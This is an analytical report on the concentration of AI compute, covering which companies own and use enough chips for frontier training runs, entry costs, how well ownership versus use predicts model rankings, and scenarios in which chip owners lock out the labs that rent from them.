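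British regulators looked at the same three partnerships as possible mergers and didn't open a full investigation into any of them. In March 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI's policy but hadn't gained control of the company. The authority's separate inquiry into cloud services, which ended in July 2025, found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the British market and that customers rarely switched providers. The inquiry recommended considering both companies for special regulation.

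The European Commission decided in 2024 that Microsoft hadn't acquired lasting control of OpenAI. In November 2025 it began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should come under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for the largest technology platforms. Since September 2025, another EU law, the Data Act, has barred cloud companies from requiring more than two months' notice from a departing customer. Its switching rules help developers leave a cloud company but don't oblige the company to keep them as customers.

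## How many owners could keep training frontier models on their own machines?

At the end of 2025, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each owned enough chips to train one very large model a year, do the research behind it and serve customers. By late November 2026, Oracle and SpaceXAI probably did too. Many more owners could complete a single smaller training run.

These counts are based only on hardware. They include chips that owners have rented out and would have to take back, and some companies that may not have people who can train a frontier model.

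### Chips needed for one run

The number of chips needed depends on the size of the run, the speed of the chips and the time available:

Chips needed = total operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds)

An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, half its 8-bit speed. At 40% utilisation, meaning it reaches 40% of that peak in practice, it performs about 3.08 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore need about 32,500 H100s for 90 days, and a run of 10²⁷ would need about 325,000.

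The table compares these needs with the whole fleets of the seven largest known owners at the end of 2025.

| Run size (operations) | H100e needed at 40% utilisation | Owners with enough | H100e needed at 20% utilisation | Owners with enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 32,500 | 7 | 65,000 | 7 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 163,000 | 7 | 325,000 | 7 |
| 10²⁷ | 325,000 | 7 | 650,000 | 6 |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 1,630,000 | 4 | 3,250,000 | 2 |

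Utilisation of 40% may be optimistic, since Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for two Chinese developers. But lowering it to 20% removes only SpaceXAI from the count of owners for a run of 10²⁷ operations. The size of the run matters more, since Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI all drop out at 5 × 10²⁷ operations, even with 40% utilisation.

Training in 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve the number of chips needed. An owner could also train for 180 days with half as many chips, but would finish three months later than its competitors.

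Other owners could manage the smallest run, which needs 32,500 H100e. Tesla reported 120,000 in September 2025, and Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000. If CoreWeave is larger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined, those 15 own fewer than 57,000 each on average, and several probably have enough. Some Chinese internet companies probably do too. That makes at least nine owners, and perhaps twenty or more. A run of 10²⁷ is much harder for a newcomer. A Chinese company would have needed about 30% of all the compute that Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025.

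### How large are frontier runs?

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed this on December 4. The count includes reinforcement learning, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A run of that size would take 90 days on less than 3% of the chips Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

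Anthropic's largest models may have taken more. Vladimir Nesov notes on the forum LessWrong that the word "most" doesn't rule out the Fable and Mythos models exceeding 10²⁶, and uses 3 × 10²⁶ as a possible figure for Fable 5. Nesov also guesses about 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a larger model whose training Anthropic has delayed until January 2027. These guesses are very uncertain. Nesov halved an earlier estimate of the computing power behind Anthropic's Opus 4 models, from 50,000 H100s to 25,000, after Kaplan's disclosure.

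Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, is still the largest training run with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued from Grok 4, the largest run would reach 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 2026 and more than 10²⁸ in 2027.

Anthropic's disclosure is a good reason to doubt that every frontier developer is still on this trend. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, said that many recent gains had come from better algorithms. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he expects that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much. But Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so another owner might need a larger run to produce an equally good model.

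A range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations seems reasonable for a frontier training run in late 2026, though some capable models may need less. IT之家 reports that since June, Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A run of that size would need only about 3,250 H100s for 90 days.

### Do the chips have to be in one place?

A large fleet may not be enough for one training run if it is spread across several sites. At the end of 2025, seven companies each owned at least 325,000 H100e, but only Amazon and Microsoft were known to have that many on one campus. SpaceXAI's two Colossus campuses had 554,000 between them, but neither had enough alone.

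By late November 2026, at least six owners had a campus large enough for a 10²⁷ FLOP training run. The five largest campuses each belonged to a different company and had more than 750,000 H100e, while Google's site at Pryor had 637,000. At 20% utilisation, the run would need 650,000 H100e, so Pryor would be slightly too small. A single cluster may also be smaller than the campus total.

Google could split the run between sites instead. If the slower links reduced utilisation from 40% to 30%, Google would need 433,000 H100e rather than 325,000, still less than a tenth of what it owned at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI owned 550,000 at that time, so it would have had to commit most of its fleet to the same run.

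### Why one run isn't enough

A company with only enough computing power for the final training run would have to get everything right the first time, so a better test is whether an owner's machines could support a whole year's work.

A 10²⁷ FLOP training run that takes 90 days on 325,000 chips uses as much compute as about 80,000 chips running all year. Final training runs took around 10% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. At that ratio, a company making one such run a year would need 800,000 chips for research and development. OpenAI used about as much compute for inference as for research and development in 2025, so adding inference brings the total to 1.6 million chips. The same calculation for a 10²⁶ FLOP run gives 160,000 chips.

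All seven of the largest owners had at least 160,000 H100e at the end of 2025, but only Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had at least 1.6 million. Oracle has probably passed 1.6 million since, because Abilene alone added about 770,000 to the 1.1 million it already had. SpaceXAI had 1.75 million by late November. CoreWeave would have needed to nearly double its fleet during 2026 to reach 1.6 million, which is plausible because the world's total grew 2.6-fold in a year.

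The ratio of research to final training is the weakest part of this calculation. At MiniMax, final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute. Using that ratio lowers the requirement from 1.6 million H100e to about 700,000, which Oracle and CoreWeave would have met at the end of 2025. Anthropic's fleet, however, was far larger than its final runs seem to require. One 10²⁶ FLOP run uses less than 1% of what 1.19 million H100e can do in a year, so ten would leave more than 90% for other work.

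Anthropic's accounts also show how much of its compute goes on research. Epoch AI compares the spending of three developers in 2025, using press reports for Anthropic and stock market filings for the two Chinese companies:

| Developer | Period | Revenue | Research and development compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.5 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion |
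| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $142 million | $38 million |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $27 million | $183 million | $9 million |

Z.ai spent nearly seven times its revenue on research and development compute, so investors were paying for most of it. Anthropic's revenue covered its inference costs but left only $1.8 billion towards its $4.1 billion of research and development compute. Research still took the larger share of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. Downing reports that less than a third of that bill went on serving customers.

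Customers have since begun to pay for more of the research. Compute cost Anthropic 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). A developer that stopped serving customers could free the compute it uses for inference, but it would need someone else to pay for research. Google and Meta can pay for research with their advertising income. Oracle and CoreWeave earn money from AI chips mainly by renting them out, so they would lose revenue on every chip they took back for training.

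How much does a shortage of research compute slow a developer down? Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

Rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (research compute)⁰·⁴⁵

In this model, a company whose researchers match a competitor's in number and skill, but who have half the research compute, makes progress 73% as fast. With a tenth of the compute, it makes progress 35% as fast. The exponents are assumptions, and Tadepalli says the article's main conclusion doesn't depend on this equation. But the model does capture how an owner with enough chips for one good run could still fall behind because its researchers would have ideas they couldn't test.

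### What happens to an owner that stops buying?

An owner's share of the world's compute falls quickly if it receives no new chips. If the world's total grows by a factor of g each year, then:

Share after t years = starting share ÷ gᵗ

The total roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, an owner that started with 25% and added nothing would have about 8% after one year and 3% after two. At the slower 2.6-fold growth of the year to late 2026, it would have nearly 10% after one year and 4% after two.

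The owner's chips would still work, though. If Google had stopped buying at the end of 2025, its five million H100e would have been enough for a yearly training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, six times the size of Grok 4's, as well as research and inference. The largest runs would pass that size about 14 months after Grok 4 if they grew fivefold a year, or more than two and a half years after it if they only doubled each year.

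Epoch AI points out that companies can do research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute, so an owner that stopped buying chips would still make progress. Better algorithms would help it get more from its old chips, but they would also help its competitors, which would have more chips for testing new algorithms. An owner cut off from new hardware might therefore remain at the frontier for a year or two, but probably not for five. By then, even its newest chips would be more than 3.9 years old, the age by which a leading chip has typically trained its last frontier model.

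Google would have to add eight million H100e to its original five million to keep a quarter of a total that grows 2.6-fold in a year. Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to two million H100e in the third quarter. A year of shipments at that rate would total eight million, which would be enough only if Anthropic and other customers received none. Otherwise, Google would need more TPUs or more chips from Nvidia.

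### Who depends least on others?

Of the seven large owners, Google depends least on other companies, mainly because it designs its own chips. Amazon comes next. Google could keep buying TPUs if Nvidia refused to sell to it, but CoreWeave in the same position would have very little to buy.

But Google still depends on Broadcom and TSMC, and TSMC also makes the other owners' chips. A long interruption at TSMC would stop all seven fleets from growing, so designing its own chips would mostly protect Google against actions by a competitor or Nvidia.

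High-bandwidth memory is another shared dependency. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it outside China. Huawei is the main exception to dependence on TSMC and Nvidia, but its output is small, mainly because its memory supply is limited.

Electricity is easier to secure than a second chipmaker like TSMC, but it still takes time. Epoch AI notes that empty land can't substitute for a data-center site with power, because the site's value lies in its grid connection, permits and equipment already on order. Anthropic's partner Fluidstack is working with several developers that already have such sites, so it can build in different places at once.

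The owners differ less clearly in their access to capital than they once did. The four largest have big, profitable businesses outside AI, whereas CoreWeave has to borrow against its contracts. In June 2026, however, Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers' combined capital spending was on course to exceed their cash flow from operations in the third quarter. They would then need to borrow, use savings or sell shares to keep increasing that spending by about 70% a year, as they have been. Lenders can't support that growth indefinitely unless AI revenue also grows quickly.

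Even renting a large fleet has become expensive. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. An owner needs more money at the start than a renter, because it pays for chips and buildings before they earn anything.

### What would it cost to enter?

Colossus 2 cost about $32,000 per H100e, including the buildings and power equipment. Epoch AI puts the cost of New Carlisle at $35 billion when it had roughly 700,000 H100e, or $50,000 each. These two prices give a rough range for what a newcomer would pay per H100e. The power figures below assume chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2.

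| Goal | H100e | IT power | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 10²⁶ | 32,500 | 27 MW | $1.0–1.6 billion |
| A yearly run of 10²⁶, with research and inference | 160,000 | 135 MW | $5–8 billion |
| One run of 10²⁷ | 325,000 | 275 MW | $10–16 billion |
| A yearly run of 10²⁷, with research and inference | 1,600,000 | 1,350 MW | $51–80 billion |

Anthropic's TPU deal suggests that the lower price is realistic. The chips cost about $34.5 billion per gigawatt, and debt for the buildings adds roughly $10.6 billion. At 1.4 million H100e per gigawatt, the total is again about $32,000 per H100e, not counting the site developers' own money. A Chinese company limited to Huawei's chips would pay much more. At Horinger's cost of $79,000 per H100e, the equipment and buildings for a yearly 10²⁷ training run would cost about $126 billion.

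A company that already had a suitable building, power and chips on order could reach the smallest goal in a few months, as the first Colossus showed. On a new site it would take about two years, by SpaceX's benchmark. Much larger sites need not take longer. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data center in two years or less, and Colossus 2 passed a million H100e in sixteen months. A well-funded newcomer would probably need between a year and a half and three years to reach the largest goal, since few newcomers have SpaceX's access to chips.

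SpaceXAI shows that a new company can enter the field. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and three years later it had the world's largest known campus. But Musk could raise billions of dollars before xAI had much revenue, and Nvidia was willing to supply it. A newcomer without either advantage would have a much harder time.

Anthropic could afford the largest goal in the table. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised, although it has promised its suppliers far more than that. It can also borrow. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt to a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Chips and sites are likely to limit an established developer more than money does.

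A government could afford a machine that meets the lower thresholds. A machine for one 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost roughly twice as much as Frontier, the US supercomputer, which cost about $600 million. Lux, with about 10,100 H100e, would take 290 days to complete that run at 40% utilisation if nobody else used it. Solstice, the 100,000-GPU machine that the US Department of Energy has planned, would take less than two weeks. It could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about four months, but only if scientists couldn't use it during that time. The Saudi company Humain planned a first phase that would also be large enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

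A newcomer's site will take two years to be ready, so it also has to aim for the frontier of two years from now. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a given budget buys about 1.7 times as much compute after two years. If frontier runs double in size each year, the bill for the largest goal rises from $51–80 billion to about $120–190 billion. If they keep growing fivefold each year, it rises to at least $750 billion, close to what the world spends on AI in a year. Pilz and colleagues similarly projected from older trends that the leading machine of 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and need nine gigawatts of power.

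Matching an existing model is much cheaper. Nesov estimates that training methods new in 2026 make each operation about three times as effective. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a developer that knew those methods could match it with 10²⁶, using about $1 billion of hardware instead of $3 billion. backslashN worries that such falling compute requirements would undermine international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. But the owners of the largest fleets can use the same methods to build better models, so a newcomer that reaches the old frontier may still be behind.

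New owners could therefore become able to train strong models long before ownership became much less concentrated. Suppose ten newcomers each bought 160,000 H100e, enough for a yearly training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Together they would spend $50 billion to $80 billion, and their machines could be running within about two years. Suppose also that the world had 52 million H100e, roughly the total for late 2026 at recent growth rates, and that the seven largest owners still held 78% of it. The newcomers' purchases would lower that share only to about 76%.

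## Does ownership or use better predict who stays at the frontier?

Use is the better guide to who has the best AI models now, and probably to who will have them in a year or two. Ownership would matter more if the companies that own the chips stopped renting them to competitors, but that hasn't happened, so nobody can test that claim directly.

Who stays at the frontier can mean three different predictions. Identifying who has the best models today only requires counting compute and testing models at about the same time. Predicting who will have them in a year or two is harder, even if developers can keep buying and renting compute as they do now. The third prediction is who would have them in a lockout, where owners keep their machines for themselves and developers that rent lose access. A measure may predict one of these well and another badly. For example, a chip rented by the month is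 as useful as an owned one for training a model this month, but it's useless to the renter in a lockout.

### Comparing the rankings

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into a single score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points, and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. Since September 2024, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year. The table shows each company's compute at the end of 2025, in millions of H100e, and its best model's score at that time and on September 1, 2026. Ranks are in brackets.

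| Company | Compute owned | Compute used by its frontier developer | Best model, end of 2025 | Best model, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 (1) | 1.58 (2) | 153.1 (2) | 157.1 (3) |
| Microsoft | 3.5 (2) | unknown | 131.0 (6) | 131.0 (6) |
| Amazon | 2.5 (3) | unknown | 123.9 (7) | 123.9 (7) |
| Meta | 2.3 (4) | 1.00 (4) | 133.0 (5) | 155.2 (5) |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 (5) | 0.62 (5) | 146.9 (4) | 156.2 (4) |
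| OpenAI | almost none (6.5) | 1.74 (1) | 155.1 (1) | 161.7 (2) |
| Anthropic | almost none (6.5) | 1.19 (3) | 150.0 (3) | 162.5 (1) |

Microsoft's and Amazon's scores didn't change because their newest models in the index date from December 2024.

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. Spearman's version is:

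ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. For compute used and the models of September 2026, the differences are 1 for OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, and 2 for Anthropic. Their squares add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48 ÷ 120 = 0.6. The other correlations are:

| Ranking at the end of 2025 | Best models, end of 2025 | Best models, September 2026 |
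|---|---|---|
| Compute used, five developers | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Compute owned, the same five | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Compute owned, all seven | −0.4 | −0.6 |

Compute used correlates closely with model quality at the same date and fairly well with quality eight months later. Compute owned correlates negatively with it at both dates.

The top three were the same in November 2026 on another index, the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60.

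### How much can five or seven companies show?

A correlation of 0.6 between two rankings of five developers is very little evidence that the rankings are related. Of the 120 ways to rank five developers, 21 would give a correlation of 0.6 or more, so two unrelated rankings would agree this well about one time in six. A correlation of 0.9 or more would happen by chance only one time in 24, but that is still weak evidence by the usual standards of statistics.

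Small errors in the index could also change the result. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.8 points, and SpaceXAI leads Meta by 1.0. The index's 90% ranges for these models are about four to six points wide. If both pairs swapped places, the correlation between use and the September models would rise from 0.6 to 0.9.

The choice of tests affects the ranking too. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of its index in October, six models from five developers each led at least one of its nine tests. On a separate test of office work, Artificial Analysis rated the best models of Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot at 1866, 1857 and 1856, each with a margin of error of about 25 points.

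Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the October index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. A score therefore partly measures how much compute goes into answering the questions, and a developer with plenty of compute can offer the more expensive settings.

The negative correlation for ownership comes largely from the choice of companies, so it doesn't mean that owning chips makes a company's models worse. OpenAI and Anthropic are in the table because they succeeded while renting. Thousands of other companies own no AI chips and have no good models, and including them would probably make the correlation positive. The result does show that owning a large fleet is neither necessary nor sufficient for leading.

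The missing estimates for Microsoft and Amazon could change the result for use. If their laboratories used less compute than the other five, the correlation for all seven in September would be 0.86. If Amazon's laboratory used the most and Microsoft's the second most, it would be −0.43. Epoch AI presumes that both use much less than Google's and Meta's laboratories, which seems likely, but it also judges their models to be much less advanced. If low use is inferred from weak models, these two companies can't count as evidence that use predicts good models.

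Good models may also lead to more compute, because they bring in money to pay for it. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that its spending on compute was then due to double in a single quarter. Anthropic agreed to rent SpaceX's chips in May and released Claude Fable 5, which took the lead in Epoch AI's index, on June 9, so most of the work on that model must have happened on other machines.

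A simple check supports this worry. The ranking of the five developers' models at the end of 2025 correlates at 0.7 with their ranking in September 2026, slightly higher than the 0.6 for compute used. The earlier ranking therefore predicts the later one about as well as compute use does. Compute may still be what keeps a leader ahead, but these figures can't separate its effect from those of good researchers and plentiful revenue.

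### Owners that don't lead

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have set every record in Epoch AI's index since GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI keeps separate lists for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and for older kinds. Of the 23 record-setting models on the two lists, 14 are from OpenAI, five from Google and four from Anthropic. Of the three companies, only Google owns a large fleet.

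Microsoft is the clearest example of why owning chips isn't enough to stay at the frontier. It rents much of its compute to others, and for years it had little reason to build a leading model because it could use OpenAI's in its own products. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (June 2026) says that "intelligence is now a function of compute", but if that were true of the compute a company owns, Microsoft would have the second-best models in the world.

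Microsoft has since begun to train models more independently. Its MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on competition mathematics problems, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 but behind Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*. No independent tests had appeared when that was published. Even if the model were as good overall as Sonnet 4.6, which has 152 points in Epoch AI's index, Microsoft would be sixth in the table.

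Amazon's Nova Pro was about 13 points behind the record when it came out in December 2024. Oracle has no frontier laboratory. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI compute, released Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026. The model scored 143, almost 20 points below the record. Nvidia may not have been trying to lead, since its best customers sell competing models.

SpaceXAI's models fell further behind as the company acquired more chips. Grok 4 came within a point of the record in July 2025. Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, was six points behind, or about five months at the recent rate of progress, although the company had just opened the world's largest campus. Some of the new chips arrived too late for that model, and the company rented others to Anthropic, which was already ahead. Renting out chips brings in money but also helps a competitor improve its models.

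Google ranks high on both ownership and use, so we can't tell from its case which matters more. It is third on both indexes. If the amount of compute alone determined rank, Google would probably be first, unless DeepMind's real share is near the bottom of Epoch AI's wide range.

Small differences in compute use don't determine how developers rank either. OpenAI had nearly twice as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2024 and about one and a half times as much a year later, but by June 2026 Anthropic was level with it or slightly ahead. A developer seems to need compute on roughly the same scale as its competitors, but better research can make up for a moderate shortage.

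### Chinese developers

The best Chinese models are only months behind, although their developers have far less compute. On September 1, 2026, three of them had almost exactly the same scores in Epoch AI's index as three of the American companies in the table:

| Chinese developer | Score | Nearest American company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot (Kimi K3) | 157.3 | Google | 157.1 |
| Alibaba (Qwen 3.8 Max) | 156.4 | SpaceXAI | 156.2 |
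| DeepSeek (V4 Pro) | 155.2 | Meta | 155.2 |

At the end of 2025, all Chinese companies together owned about as much compute, counting smuggled chips, as OpenAI alone was using, though they also rent some abroad. However they divided it, no single Chinese developer is likely to have had nearly as much as Google DeepMind. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes Moonshot as competing with Anthropic and OpenAI "with far, far fewer resources".

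How far behind they are depends on the tests. OpenAI had passed Kimi K3's score on Epoch AI's index about four months before Moonshot released the model. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) ranked Kimi K3 third overall with 57 points, three behind the leader. In Moonshot's own comparison of 35 tests, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). But a developer naturally chooses tests that its model does well on.

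The gap looked larger in October. Willison reports that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' old index, where Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. On the new version, K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Opus 5.5 still scored 58, so changing the tests widened the gap from three points to 12.

A likely explanation is that 60% of the new index uses private questions or answers, which developers can't train on. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern among models whose weights anyone can download, which include most of the leading Chinese ones. They were 8–10 months behind on private tests and 4–6 months behind on public ones. But private tests don't explain every gap. One of the largest in October was on HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult questions that Artificial Analysis lists as not private. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Opus 5.5 scored 68%, possibly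 because Kimi has less knowledge.

Better algorithms partly explain how Chinese developers do so much with so little compute. Moonshot developed a new way for each layer of a model to draw on the results of earlier layers. In its experiments, a model with this change performed as well as an ordinary one with 20% less training compute, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. An improvement of that size makes compute go 1.25 times as far. Making up for a tenfold shortage would take about ten such improvements (1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3), and they would all have to work together. Moonshot also published its method, so competitors with more chips can use it too.

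Developers can also learn from other companies' models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. This saves much of the work of discovering how to produce those answers. Microsoft distilled OpenAI's models when it built its Phi series, which helped it match an older OpenAI model but not the newest one. Phi-4 scored 131 in December 2024, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-4o, but o1, which OpenAI released that same month, scored 143.

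It is hard to say how much Chinese developers owe to distillation, and the practice is politically disputed. An open letter backed by large technology companies urged policymakers not to confuse it with unlawful copying of models, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. A developer that relies on distillation needs access to another company's frontier model, so it is vulnerable to a different kind of lockout. Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf showed how quickly a company can withdraw such access.

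The Chinese cases suggest that a developer needs less compute to follow the leaders than to lead. No Chinese model appears among Epoch AI's 23 record-setters, but several came out within months of the record and used a fraction of the chips. Neither the compute a developer owned nor the compute it used would have predicted that. Staying so close may become harder, because the six leading Chinese AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI.

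### What would happen in a lockout?

If every owner kept to its contracts, a lockout would start slowly. SpaceX could take back its chips from Anthropic by the end of May 2027, but Amazon's and Google's agreements last for years. Renters would mainly lose access to new machines.

Anthropic was using roughly 2.5–2.9 million H100e in late 2026, about 5% of the world's total. If SpaceX took its chips back and nobody supplied new ones, Anthropic would have about 1.5 million. That would be a serious loss for a developer that needs to grow. A year later, with the world's total 2.6 times as large, its share would be about 1%. It could still train large models, since 1.5 million H100e is nearly enough for one training run of 10²⁷ operations a year, along with the related research and service to customers. But Google would have many times as much compute for trying out new ideas.

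A complete lockout is unlikely because the owners have different interests. Google and SpaceX would gain if Anthropic fell behind, but Oracle and CoreWeave have no competing models and would lose rent. OpenAI gets much of its compute from Oracle and CoreWeave, so it is better protected than its tiny share of ownership suggests. The chip makers would also have to cooperate, because otherwise a developer with enough money could buy chips from them directly.

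### Compute that nobody else can withdraw

Neither ownership nor use directly measures how well a developer would survive a lockout. A better measure might be the compute that nobody else can lawfully take away from it within a year:

Secure compute = compute owned − owned compute promised to others for more than a year + compute rented on terms that the owner can't end within a year

The middle term matters because an owner can't use a machine that it has promised to someone else. The following figures, in millions of H100e, are only illustrative because most of the contracts are secret.

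| Company | Date | Owned | Used for its own work | Secure for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | End of 2025 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 3.4–5.0 |
| SpaceX | Late November 2026 | 1.75 | 0.1–0.5 | 1.75 |
| Anthropic | Late November 2026 | almost none | 2.5–2.9 | about 1.5 |

For Google, the lower figure assumes that outside cloud customers have contracts longer than a year for everything they use, which was about a third of Google's compute. The higher figure assumes that none of them have contracts that long. Both leave out the chips Google bought in 2026, so its true figure is now larger.

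SpaceX's secure compute is several times what it uses, because it can take back within six months everything it rents to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's figure excludes the chips it rents from SpaceX and includes all its other contracts on the assumption that they have at least a year to run, which is likely for Amazon's and Google's chips but less certain for the rest.

On this measure, SpaceX ranks slightly ahead of Anthropic, although Anthropic uses at least five times as much compute. The order depends on the one-year limit. With a three-month limit, Anthropic would have 2.5–2.9 million H100e and SpaceX no more than 0.5 million, because SpaceX can't recover any of the rented chips in that time. With a five-year limit, the measure would be nearly useless, because today's chips will be too old for frontier training by then.

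New leases could also change the order quickly. Anthropic's TPUs from the AI XPV Platform count as secure once they arrive, because the lease lasts five years. If deliveries keep pace with the planned loans, these TPUs should add about a million H100e by summer 2027. Anthropic would then have about 2.5 million secure H100e, more than SpaceX has now.

Secure compute excludes researchers, software and money. It also assumes that everyone keeps their promises. SpaceX could still lose its machines to its lenders or a government. This measure would be most useful for comparing companies that already have good laboratories.

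### Is it easier to build a laboratory or a fleet?

If an owner can build a good laboratory faster than a laboratory can acquire its own chips, ownership better predicts who would survive a lockout. Meta is the best evidence that an owner can. At the end of 2025, its best model was 22 points below the record in Epoch AI's index, or about a year and a half behind at the recent rate of progress. Mark Zuckerberg had been recruiting researchers with enormous pay and the promise of "industry-leading levels of compute". By August 2026, the gap was seven points, or about six months. In September, Artificial Analysis ranked Meta's newest model behind only those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

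xAI was also quick, and almost matched the record two years after it was founded. Microsoft and Amazon might therefore need only a year or two to produce models close to the frontier if they gave their own laboratories enough chips. Recruiting would be easier in a lockout, because researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic would want to work where the machines were. An owner wouldn't even have to catch up with the old leaders immediately. It could start six months behind and overtake them while they were short of compute.

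These examples may make it look easier than it is. Meta had a large research organisation before its hiring campaign, and xAI had Elon Musk's money and reputation. Amazon has owned far more compute than xAI throughout but has had no comparable success. Neither Meta nor xAI has taken the lead.

A developer without its own chips would probably need somewhat longer to build a large enough fleet than Meta needed to rebuild its laboratory, so owners have the advantage in a sudden, complete lockout. But Anthropic and OpenAI have already started to secure chips and buildings, and they could keep using most of their rented machines in the meantime. They also have a record of turning compute into the best models and then into revenue, which is harder for an owner to buy.

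For the next year or two, use still seems to be a better predictor than ownership of who stays at the frontier. A complete lockout of labs that rent their computing power would require Amazon, Google and Microsoft to give up the $276 billion that Anthropic alone has promised them, and Oracle to turn away OpenAI, its most important AI customer. A partial lockout is much more plausible. If SpaceX gives Anthropic notice in 2027 and uses the returned chips to train Grok, the models that both companies release over the following year will be the first direct evidence of how much ownership matters.
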